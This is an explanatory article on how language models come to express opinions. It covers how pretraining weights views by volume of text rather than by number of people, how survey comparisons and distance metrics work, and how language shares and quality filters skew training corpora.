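# Whose values language models learn from their training text

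## How a language model comes to express opinions

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and it responds to questions about religion or immigration as readily as to questions about chemistry. Some people write far more of that text than others, so researchers want to know whose views the responses resemble. They usually give the model a questionnaire that pollsters have already given to people.

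In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put survey questions to a model from the AI company Anthropic. One was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, with the options "Morally acceptable", "Morally unacceptable", "Not a moral issue" and "Depends on the situation". The model gave a probability of 67.3% to "Depends on the situation" and 0.8% to "Morally unacceptable". About 31% of Americans and about 31% of Russians chose "Morally unacceptable".

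The model's percentages come from the calculation it performs at every step of writing. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. To get a poll result, researchers give the model a question with lettered options, end the text where the answer should come, and record the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the four letters get 0.36, 0.18, 0.04 and 0.02, and other tokens get the remaining 0.40, dividing each letter's probability by 0.60 gives 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%.

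That list of shares is the model's opinion distribution. It has the same form as a poll result, but 31% here is the chance that a single run will produce that letter, rather than the share of respondents who picked the option. If the software always takes the most likely token, a user will see "Depends on the situation" every time.

A model's "opinion" here is just the answer it expresses, and the word does not imply any inner conviction. Santurkar and colleagues use it for brevity and take the answers to reflect the views of the people who helped make the model. When Anthropic's model wrote out its answer to the question about unmarried adults, it chose "Depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it had no personal beliefs on such issues.

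### From raw text to assistant

The probabilities come from training, and different people influence each stage. Most companies disclose little about their data, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and code for every stage of training the Olmo 3 family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Olmo 3's developers repeated this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The procedure treats opinions the same way as grammar or geography. A model can better predict how a sermon or a letter to the editor will continue if it has learned what preachers and letter-writers tend to believe. The contributors at this stage are the people who wrote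 the text, few of whom had a language model in mind.

Data curators decide which of those authors' text the model trains on and how often it appears. The Olmo team started from a pool of about 9 trillion cleaned tokens and made a mix of about 6 trillion. They removed duplicates, set the proportions of different sources, added a large collection of academic PDFs and repeated documents that scored well on measures of quality. After pretraining, they trained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, a stage called "midtraining", and then ran a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, meaning one that has had pretraining but no tuning as an assistant. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question.

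A base model does not exactly reflect the web, because people choose its training text. The Olmo 3 team, for example, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later training. Such choices complicate any comparison between base models and assistants.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, called a tuned model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on the same next-token prediction, now using example conversations where the assistant answers well. Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, and makes answers like the accepted one more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which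 reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports post-training on 2.1 million example conversations and 150,000 preference pairs. About 270,000 of the conversations are mathematics problems, so a good deal of post-training has no obvious bearing on values.

At this stage, people called annotators write or compare answers. For the Anthropic model in the opening example, Durmus and colleagues report that the human feedback was mostly in English and came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Machines now do part of this work. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include synthetic examples, and Anthropic has its models critique and revise their own answers against written principles, as Fortune (2026) describes.

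Anthropic's current version of those principles is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have and lists "several Claude models" among its authors. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that dozens of employees have contributed text to the Spec, and that it combines a small set of fixed rules with a larger set of defaults that users and developers can override. It also concedes that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

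A few dozen people write rules for a model that has already learned from text by a vast number of people. These numbers don't show how much influence each group has, because a short stage at the end of training can change an answer a lot or hardly at all. Durmus and colleagues used a model with mostly English pretraining text, mostly North American feedback, and principles that encouraged non-US perspectives. They wrote that they could not tell beforehand what the combined effect would be.

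### Default stance, steerability and knowledge

The model's answers to the question about unmarried adults also depend heavily on the prompt. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer it, the share for "Morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%. "Morally acceptable" got 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen it. It makes little sense to ask which answer is the model's real opinion, because the prompts measure different things.

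A model's default stance is the distribution of opinions it gives when the prompt names no person, group or country. Steerability is how closely the model matches a group's views when told to answer as that group. Knowledge of who believes what is a separate ability to state what share of a group holds each view.

Claude Opus 4.6 can describe views that it does not give by default, when a prompt mentions no group. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) asked it to estimate how various groups of Americans had answered 59 questions about the economy. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, it scored 0.119 for people who call themselves very liberal and 0.174 for people who call themselves very conservative. Guessing equal shares for every option would have scored 0.343 and 0.235. The two groups disagree with each other, so no single default stance could be that close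 to both. A model may also lack a default stance on some subjects. In *MillStone* (2025), a test of nine models on contested issues, the older Claude Opus 4 often refused when a neutral prompt asked for a stance.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) directly tested the difference between these measures in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They gave four models 101 questions from an international values survey in several forms: with no country mentioned, with a note that the user came from a certain country, with an instruction to answer as a person from that country, and with a request to predict how such a person would answer. GPT-5.4's distance from the real national answers, again on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.343 with no country in the prompt. It fell to 0.313 when the model answered in character and to 0.270 when it made a prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.6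 showed no such gap between answering in character and predicting (0.291 and 0.293), so the size of the difference depends on the model. The distinction still matters for every model, because a claim that a system "represents Egyptians well" could be based on any of these prompts.

A model's outputs also may not match the information it has. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the exact bias of a coin and had them simulate a flip. The next-token probabilities for heads and tails were well off the stated bias, but when the models wrote the probabilities as percentages, they were about right. The same mismatch appears with opinions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had three models predict the views of national groups, and on 37% of the questions the option with the highest written percentage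 was not the one with the highest next-token probability.

### The human yardsticks

All of these comparisons need reliable data on people. For the United States, most researchers use the American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 adults. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* explains that nobody can volunteer for it, because since 2018 the Center has recruited members by mailing invitations to a random sample of home addresses. Members answer online or by telephone, in English or Spanish, and statisticians weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Santurkar and colleagues built their question set, OpinionQA, from this panel's surveys.

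Even a careful poll is an imperfect measure of public opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) got answers from 9,750 of the 11,184 panel members it approached in a May and June 2026 survey, but the cumulative response rate was 3% after counting people who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out. Weighting corrects for known differences such as age and education, but it cannot guarantee that the people who agree to take surveys think like those who do not.

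The World Values Survey serves a similar purpose across countries, with questions on religion, family, trust, politics and morality. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, describes the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 94,278 people in 65 nations after data cleaning. Interviewers met most of them face to face at home, so the survey includes people who write nothing online. Its age is a drawback, because a model from 2026 is compared with answers that may be nine years old.

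Researchers often summarize World Values Survey results on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which plots each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mostly tracks how important religion is in a society. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) ties this second axis to how freely people can plan their lives apart from obligations to kin. The two axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators. This figure describes national averages, and people within one country can still differ enormously.

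Most psychological research has studied people from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, or WEIRD. Joseph Henrich and colleagues introduced the term in 2010 to point out that such people are unusual by world standards. Atari and colleagues write that people from WEIRD societies are, on average, more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority.

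### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

With an opinion distribution for the model and another for a human group, the remaining step is to say how far apart they are. Two measures do most of the work. For a question with $K$ options, let $H(i)$ be the share of people who choose option $i$ and $M(i)$ the model's share. Total variation distance adds up the differences option by option and halves the sum:

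$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |H(i) - M(i)|$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no option in common. It ignores the order of the options. Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. Picture each distribution as piles of earth on a row of evenly spaced spots: the distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. In symbols, it compares running totals:

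$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{j=1}^{i} \big(H(j) - M(j)\big) \right|$$

The surveys that Durmus and colleagues used include the statement "On the whole, men make better business executives than women do". This example uses that statement with invented numbers for the public and for two models.

| Option | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Agree | 20% | 20% | 20% |
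| Disagree | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Disagree strongly | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Neither model gives the answer "Disagree strongly", which 30% of people chose. Model A moves that 30% one step, to "Disagree", and Model B moves it three steps, to "Agree strongly". Total variation is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30 for both models. Wasserstein distance sums the gaps between running totals, which for people are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70. Model A's are 0.10, 0.30 and 1.00, so its distance is 0.30. Model B's are 0.40, 0.60 and 1.00, so its distance is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.90. Most readers would call Model B the worse match, and only Wasserstein distance reflects that difference.

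For this reason Santurkar and colleagues prefer Wasserstein distance for opinion scales. They divide it by its largest possible value, which is 3 for four options, and subtract the result from 1 to get an "alignment" score, here 0.90 for Model A and 0.70 for Model B. But the measure needs options with a natural order, and the options in the question about unmarried adults have none. Total variation is better for that question, and the option "Morally unacceptable" alone puts the model at least 0.30 away from both Americans and Russians.

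Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Meister and colleagues also call their measure alignment, but theirs is an average total variation, so a lower number is better. A good score can also be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their answers matched the percentages an Olmo model gave when the prompt named no group. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, and the models in that study tended to give fairly even percentages.

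## Why pretraining counts text and not people

Someone who writes a hundred forum posts about immigration contributes about a hundred times as much to a language model's training text as someone who writes one, and someone who never posts contributes nothing. Pretraining doesn't correct for this text-volume weighting, because next-token prediction treats every token the same, whoever wrote it. A base model therefore learns how common a view is in text, which can be very different from how common it is among people.

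### From next-token prediction to a weighted average

At each position in the text, the training algorithm computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The average loss over the whole training text, or corpus, is called the cross-entropy, and pretraining adjusts the model to reduce it.

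Take a passage that breaks off just where its author is about to accept or reject some claim. Suppose these words occur 1,000 times in the corpus, and "yes" follows 600 times and "no" 400 times. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $p$, its average loss at this point is

$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

The average loss is 0.87 at $p = 0.3$, 0.67 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.98 at $p = 0.9$. It is lowest at 0.6, the proportion of "yes" in the text. Complete certainty about "yes" would be the worst choice, because every "no" would then produce an infinite loss. The same reasoning works for any number of possible continuations. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), with enough data, a flexible enough model and effective optimization, the predictions should converge to the true conditional distribution, which is how often each continuation follows a given context.

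Now sort those 1,000 occurrences by who wrote them. Let $N_g(x)$ be the number of times context $x$ occurs in text by group $g$, let $N_g(x,y)$ be the number of times continuation $y$ follows it there, and let $N(x)$ be the total for all groups. Then

$$p(y|x) = \sum_g \frac{N_g(x,y)}{N(x)} = \sum_g \frac{N_g(x)}{N(x)}\cdot\frac{N_g(x,y)}{N_g(x)} = \sum_g w_g(x)\,p_g(y|x)$$

Here $p_g(y|x)$ is how often group $g$ continues $x$ with $y$, and the weight $w_g(x)$ is the group's share of the text in which $x$ occurs. Statisticians call this weighted average a mixture. The formula holds for any division of the authors into groups, even one group per author. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorize, uses the same form for writing style, with one component per author or demographic group.

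In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a special case in which all authors have equal weight and write in the same contexts, and they leave the general case to later work. The version with unequal weights is not in their paper, but it follows from the counting above alone. That version does not use the number of people in each group.

### A small group that outweighs a large one

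An invented example shows how much this can matter. Group A is 20% of the population and writes 80% of the text on some topic, while group B makes up the rest of the population and writes the rest of the text. A certain claim has the support of 70% of group A and 20% of group B. We can assume for now that each group's writing accurately reflects its members' opinions.

| What is counted | Weight of A | Weight of B | Share endorsing the claim |
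|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | 0.80 | 30% |
| All text on the topic | 0.80 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Text in B's language | 0.10 | 0.90 | 25% |

Suppose group A is 20% of a population and group B is the other 80%, and a claim is endorsed by 70% of A and 20% of B. In a poll, 30% of people would endorse the claim (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2). But if members of A write 16 times as much per person as members of B, they produce 80% of the text, and a model that matched the text perfectly would endorse the claim 60% of the time, even though nobody has lied or deleted anything. A ratio of six to one would be enough to split the text evenly.

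The third row changes only the language of the prompt. Members of A write little in B's language, so B's weight is 0.9 and the model endorses the claim 25% of the time. Both 60% and 25% are default stances, since neither prompt names a group, and neither matches the population's 30%. The weights depend on the context, so there is no single set that a developer could look up and correct.

B's views are still in the model when the prompt is in A's language, but they have a lower weight. *SoK* reports a theoretical result that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can bring out any one component of the mixture. A model's default stance can therefore be close to A's even if a prompt can steer it towards B's.

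### What sets the weights

It helps to break the weight into parts. Let $n_g$ be the number of people in group $g$, $t_g(x)$ the average number of times each of them writes something containing $x$, and $c_g(x)$ the average number of times the training run uses each of those passages. Then

$$w_g(x) = \frac{n_g\,t_g(x)\,c_g(x)}{\sum_h n_h\,t_h(x)\,c_h(x)}$$

Population enters through $n_g$, but the other two factors can outweigh it. The writing rate $t_g(x)$ depends on both the person and the topic. Someone who writes about vaccines every day but never about pensions has a lot of influence only on the subject of vaccines. People who write constantly about a controversy may well be unrepresentative of those who have an opinion on it.

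Developers control most of $c_g(x)$. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Ettinger and colleagues report that filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and that the language filter kept only documents that contain English. Under that filter, $c$ would be almost zero for B's writing in its own language, so the model would be trained on almost none of the text in the third row of the table.

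The team then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents. Exact copies alone made up 67% of the filtered pool. If 500 websites carry the same newspaper column, the columnist's opinion counts 500 times before deduplication and once afterwards. It isn't obvious which count better measures opinion, because some copies exist because people liked the column enough to republish it, while others are made automatically by software.

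After removing duplicates, some developers put copies back in a controlled way. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, explains that starting from unique documents lets developers set the distribution themselves instead of inheriting it from the source. *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents a web collection covering 1,868 combinations of language and script, describes an earlier scheme that repeats a document 3 times if it had two to five duplicates and 10 times if it had more than 1,000. Its own scheme groups documents by number of copies, checks how many in each group fail the quality filters, and repeats documents from the best-performing group 10 times. In French, documents with no copies and those with the most copies both did badly. A much-copied opinion can therefore gain or lose weight depending on which scheme the developer uses.

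Repetition changes the relative weight of texts only if some are repeated more than others. Training on the entire corpus four times leaves those weights unchanged. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have exhausted the high-quality public text and so have to repeat data, but they don't repeat everything equally. For example, the Olmo 3 pool held 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and the final mix contained 152 billion. The formula probably overstates the effect of heavy repetition, since Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit falls quickly after a few repeats.

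Deduplication can also erase evidence that a view is popular. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) finds that for more capable models, documents with the same meaning in different words push training in the same direction, much as exact copies do. A developer might therefore want to remove such documents as redundant. If a thousand people had independently written that a law is unjust, a filter that did this might keep only one of their documents.

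### People and views with almost no weight

If $t_g$ is zero, the group's weight is zero, however large the group is. This applies to people who cannot write, people who are offline and the very many people who read the web without posting. A group can have no weight even if its language is on the web. In 70% of *FineWeb2*'s language-script combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on a Bible translation can learn the language's grammar, but will learn very little about what today's speakers think of divorce.

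A view can also be missing from the text of a group that writes a lot. The mixture contains $p_g(y|x)$, which describes what people in the group write, and people don't write down everything they believe. Some opinions are embarrassing or dangerous to publish, and others seem too obvious to mention. In group B, 20% endorse the claim. If the endorsers are four times as likely to write about it as everyone else, endorsements make up 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8), or half, of B's text about it. A developer who weighted A and B by their population shares would still get the wrong answer, because B's text would still overrepresent the endorsers.

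### Comparison with voting rules

Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Under one such rule, called random dictatorship or random ballot, everyone writes their favorite option on a ballot, and the option on one randomly drawn ballot wins. An option with 30% of the ballots has a 30% chance of winning.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) suggest in a short appendix to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that pretrained models implicitly do something similar, with the contributors to the dataset as voters and their influence proportional to the amount of text they wrote. They give no proof, but most of one follows from the mixture formula. Drawing at random from the passages that contain $x$, and copying what follows, produces each continuation $y$ with probability $p(y|x)$. Each passage therefore counts as one vote, and a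 prolific author has thousands of votes.

The comparison to drawing a single ballot also holds for long answers. In the two-group example, A wrote 80% of all the relevant text but 93% (0.56 / 0.60) of the text that endorses the claim. Once a base model has sampled an endorsement, that endorsement is part of the context, so the next sentence comes almost entirely from A's distribution. A sampled essay should therefore mostly keep to one outlook, and the disagreement shows up only across many samples.

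A real random ballot satisfies a condition called anonymity, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues define as treating all individuals symmetrically. If two voters swap opinions, the odds of each outcome stay the same. Weighting opinions by text volume violates this condition, because the corpus changes when a daily blogger swaps opinions with a person who never writes, even though a poll of the population would give the same result.

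Counting text instead of people also invites manipulation. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under a random dictatorship, where a lottery picks one person to decide for everyone. They also prove that a single model can reproduce the lottery's expected effect on everyone's welfare, provided that each person's preferences are a linear function of a shared set of features. These theorems concern preferences that a developer collects and then weights. People who write web text partly choose their own weights, because they can gain influence by publishing the same opinion a thousand times in slightly different words.

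The software often takes the most likely token at each step instead of drawing one at random. This turns the lottery into something like plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. In the example, the model would endorse the claim every time in A's language and never in B's, although 30% of the population endorses it.

Zhang and colleagues describe the same effect as a majority vote and show that it can be useful. They trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at a rating of around 1500 when it nearly always chose its most likely move. Weak players make different mistakes, so each mistake tends to be rarer than a good move. This reasoning applies poorly to opinions, because a rare view on assisted dying may just be the view of a small group, whereas a rare chess move is often a blunder.

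Text also has the vote-splitting problem of plurality voting. Suppose 40% of the relevant passages support a policy, all with one stock phrase, and 60% oppose it in three different wordings, each used in 20% of the passages. The most likely continuation is the supportive phrase. A multiple-choice survey avoids this because all the opponents choose the same letter, which is one reason a model's survey answers and its free writing could support different positions.

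A third oddity comes from combining rankings. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob ranks green over red over blue, and Carla ranks blue over green over red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds such inconsistencies in language models, and a mixture of several rankings often predicts a model's choices better than one ranking does. A mixture of authors would produce this pattern, but other things might too, and the result doesn't tie each ranking to a group of people.

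Neither rule gives each person one vote, which matters if a model is used as a substitute for public opinion. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, propose that courts use patterns in model output as evidence of shared understandings when a legal standard is vague. A judge deciding the ordinary meaning of a word needs to know something close to how often people use it in text. But text can mislead a judge about what the public considers reasonable, because a small group can write most of it, as a fifth of the people did in the two-group example.

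Post-training adds other rules for combining preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) likens learning from annotators' comparisons to a Borda count, in which options earn points for their place in each voter's ranking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note that such learning can turn a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference.

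### Where real models depart from the formula

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution. Real models seem to follow text frequencies fairly closely where researchers have been able to count them. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the Olmo 3 models. They then asked tuned versions of the models which of two names was more popular. The ranking from the larger model's answers correlated with the counts at 0.80 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

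This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with an accurate idea of fame would also have scored well. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.76 with the same counts. The rarest names are more informative, because page views hardly correlated with the counts there (0.10), while the model's judgments still did to some extent (0.31). The study covered judgments of fame rather than opinions, so it supports the mechanism without testing it on values.

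A model with limited capacity may learn almost nothing from a small source. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers). When the biographies made up a quarter of the mix or less, the model could recall almost none of the facts. Above 30%, recall began to rise. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, the model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and could still recall almost nothing. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it lowers the loss most.

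A small group's influence can therefore fall faster than its share of the text. But a yes-or-no position takes far less capacity to store than the birthplaces and employers of 320,000 people, and larger models have lower thresholds. A large model has probably learned that a small religious community opposes contraception, but it is less likely to have learned the community's reasons or the arguments among its members.

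Models can also favor one side when the text is evenly split. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was about 49%, although solutions following a differently designed false rule were somewhat less probable than correct ones. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case. This result may not carry over from arithmetic to opinions. If it does, training would weaken scattered misconceptions but not rival moral outlooks, because each outlook is reasonably consistent.

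A more basic problem is that most contexts never occur in the corpus. The formula divides by $N(x)$, which is zero for a new prompt. Zhang and colleagues face this problem in chess, where hardly any position after about the fifteenth move has come up before, and their model still plays sensibly because it treats similar positions alike. Likewise, a language model has to work out its answer to an unfamiliar survey question from sermons, comment threads and news reports that resemble it. The answer then depends on the weights of the people who wrote the text the model treats as similar, and nobody can tell from the corpus which text that will be.

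The model also uses the same internal numbers in every context, so training on A's text changes its predictions in B's language. The 25% in the table assumes that training on one language has no effect on predictions in the other. With four times as much text on the topic from A as from B, a real model's answer in B's language could easily fall between 25% and 60%.

Finally, authors write down many views that they do not hold. Novelists write speeches for villains, lawyers argue for their clients, and a historian of the Inquisition may set out the case for burning heretics in more detail than any living believer. The formula counts all of this as the authors' text. The surrounding words often show whose view it is, and a model has to use them to predict text well, so a phrase such as "the inquisitors held that" can keep the opinion from becoming part of the model's default stance. A model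 could also learn who believes what largely from such passages, including the beliefs of people who wrote almost nothing themselves.

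## Who wrote the training text

Web pages rarely state their authors' age, sex or schooling, so nobody can work out the weights in the mixture formula for most groups of people. Language is the main exception, because software can detect it on almost any page.

### Languages and their speakers

Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages collected by a nonprofit of the same name. In a blog post, Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always been biased towards English and asked speakers of other languages to submit the addresses of sites they knew.

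In the table below, the shares of speakers and of Common Crawl pages come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open corpus of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The last column is an estimate for the entire web, updated in April 2026, from *WWW State of Multilingualism* by OBDILCI, an observatory that tracks languages online.

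| Language | World's speakers | Common Crawl pages | HPLT 3.0 tokens | Whole web (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 55% | 20.1% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | – | 19.0% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | – | 3.7% |
| French | 3.8% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Russian | 3.1% | 6.5% | – | 3.8% |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | – | 2.2% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | – | 2.2% |

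The HPLT column has gaps because the paper's summary lists only nine languages besides English, all of them European. The summary gives Spanish and French as shares of the non-English text, and the table shows them converted to shares of all the text.

English's share of the pages in Common Crawl is 2.3 times its share of speakers. The ratio is more than 3.5 for German and Japanese, and about one sixth for Arabic. Compared with Arabic, the archive holds roughly 13 times as many pages per speaker in English and 21 times as many in German.

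If OBDILCI's estimate is right, much of this imbalance comes from how Common Crawl collects pages rather than from the web itself, but the estimate is hard to check. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, but it counts sites, not pages. OBDILCI puts Chinese at only 2.8% on the million most visited sites, but warns that the rankings behind that list favor European languages. The evidence is clearer for Arabic, whose share of Common Crawl is lower than its share in either of OBDILCI's counts.

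Developers then change the shares again. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which documents a small model for classifying and searching text, reports that English makes up 47.5% of the first training stage and 29.8% of the last. The other languages get shares in proportion to the square root of their available text, so a language with 100 times as much text as another gets only 10 times the share. Russian makes up 4.7% of the first stage and Yiddish 0.05%.

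*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes an open model with a trillion parameters whose pretraining corpus was 4% multilingual data. The developers found that lower-quality text in some languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could considerably lower the model's scores on English and Chinese tests, which gives developers a reason to leave such text out. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their data mixtures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the training text for a current Claude or GPT model is in Arabic.

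### The people behind the pages

Figures on individual authors are older and less complete. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, reviewed research on the sources that developers then favored. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% who called themselves conservative. Wikipedia has long had a shortage of women editors, few of its editors live in rural areas, and a small number of people write most of its content. In 2018, racial minorities made up 17% of US newsroom staff, compared with 37% of the population.

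None of these figures covers education, and they may be out of date. The evidence on writers' countries is also indirect. Gururangan and colleagues report that an Anglo-American perspective dominates English Wikipedia, where the ten people mentioned most often are seven US presidents, two prominent figures in Christianity and Queen Victoria. *Infini-News* (2026) reports that about 37% of the 1.36 billion articles in Common Crawl's news archive are in English.

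Reddit's young, mostly male users also influenced training data by selecting other people's writing. To train GPT-2, an early model, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In an open copy of that corpus, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of authors. It draws on 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl that had an "about" page in English, and uses software to extract what the owners wrote about themselves. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organizations. Among individuals, jobs in the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media were the most common. The most common countries were the United States and the United Kingdom, followed by India, Canada and Australia.

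Even these are inferences, because Lucy and colleagues assigned each site to the country its "about" page mentioned most. Their hand checks suggest this is right about 91% of the time when the page names a place. Their method also misses anyone who writes only on other people's sites, including forums and comment sections, where a lot of argument about politics and morals takes place.

Many pages express no one's moral outlook. In the larger European languages in HPLT 3.0, text meant to sell something is about as common as news and other narrative, or more common. Some pages now have no human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 collection contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was higher in English than in other languages,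 and higher on the least-linked sites (27.5%) than on the most-linked ones (11.6%). These figures include pages that a person wrote and AI only edited, so the share with no human author must be smaller.

### How a quality filter works

Before training, developers usually discard or give less weight to pages they consider low-quality. OpenAI described the filter it used for GPT-3, its 2020 model, in enough detail for Gururangan and colleagues to rebuild it.

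They started with two sets of text, each of about 240 million words. The reference set came from sources that OpenAI had taken to be good: Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and pages linked from Reddit. The other set was a random sample of Common Crawl. A program counted the words and short word sequences in each document. A statistical method called logistic regression then gave each sequence a weight, positive if it was typical of the reference set and negative if it was typical of the random pages. The score of a new document is

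$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\right)}}$$

where $x_j$ measures how often sequence $j$ occurs, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. If the sum in the inner brackets is 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12. The developer then samples documents so that those with high scores are more likely to stay in the corpus.

The score measures how closely a text resembles the reference set, not how accurate or skillfully written it is. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry tended to score lower than fan fiction. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

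To find out whose writing the filter rated highest, the researchers used it to score articles from US high school newspapers, which they could match to census data by ZIP code. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and included 968 schools in the main analysis. Larger schools and schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher, even after adjusting for the other factors. The individual effects were modest. The average score was one point higher for each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree, and for each doubling of home values. Schools in entirely urban counties scored about seven points higher than those in entirely rural ones. Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

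Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those that used words such as "I" or "you" scored five points lower. A filter like this would skew the opinion articles in a corpus towards national politics and an impersonal style, whoever wrote them.

### Whose pages the filters remove

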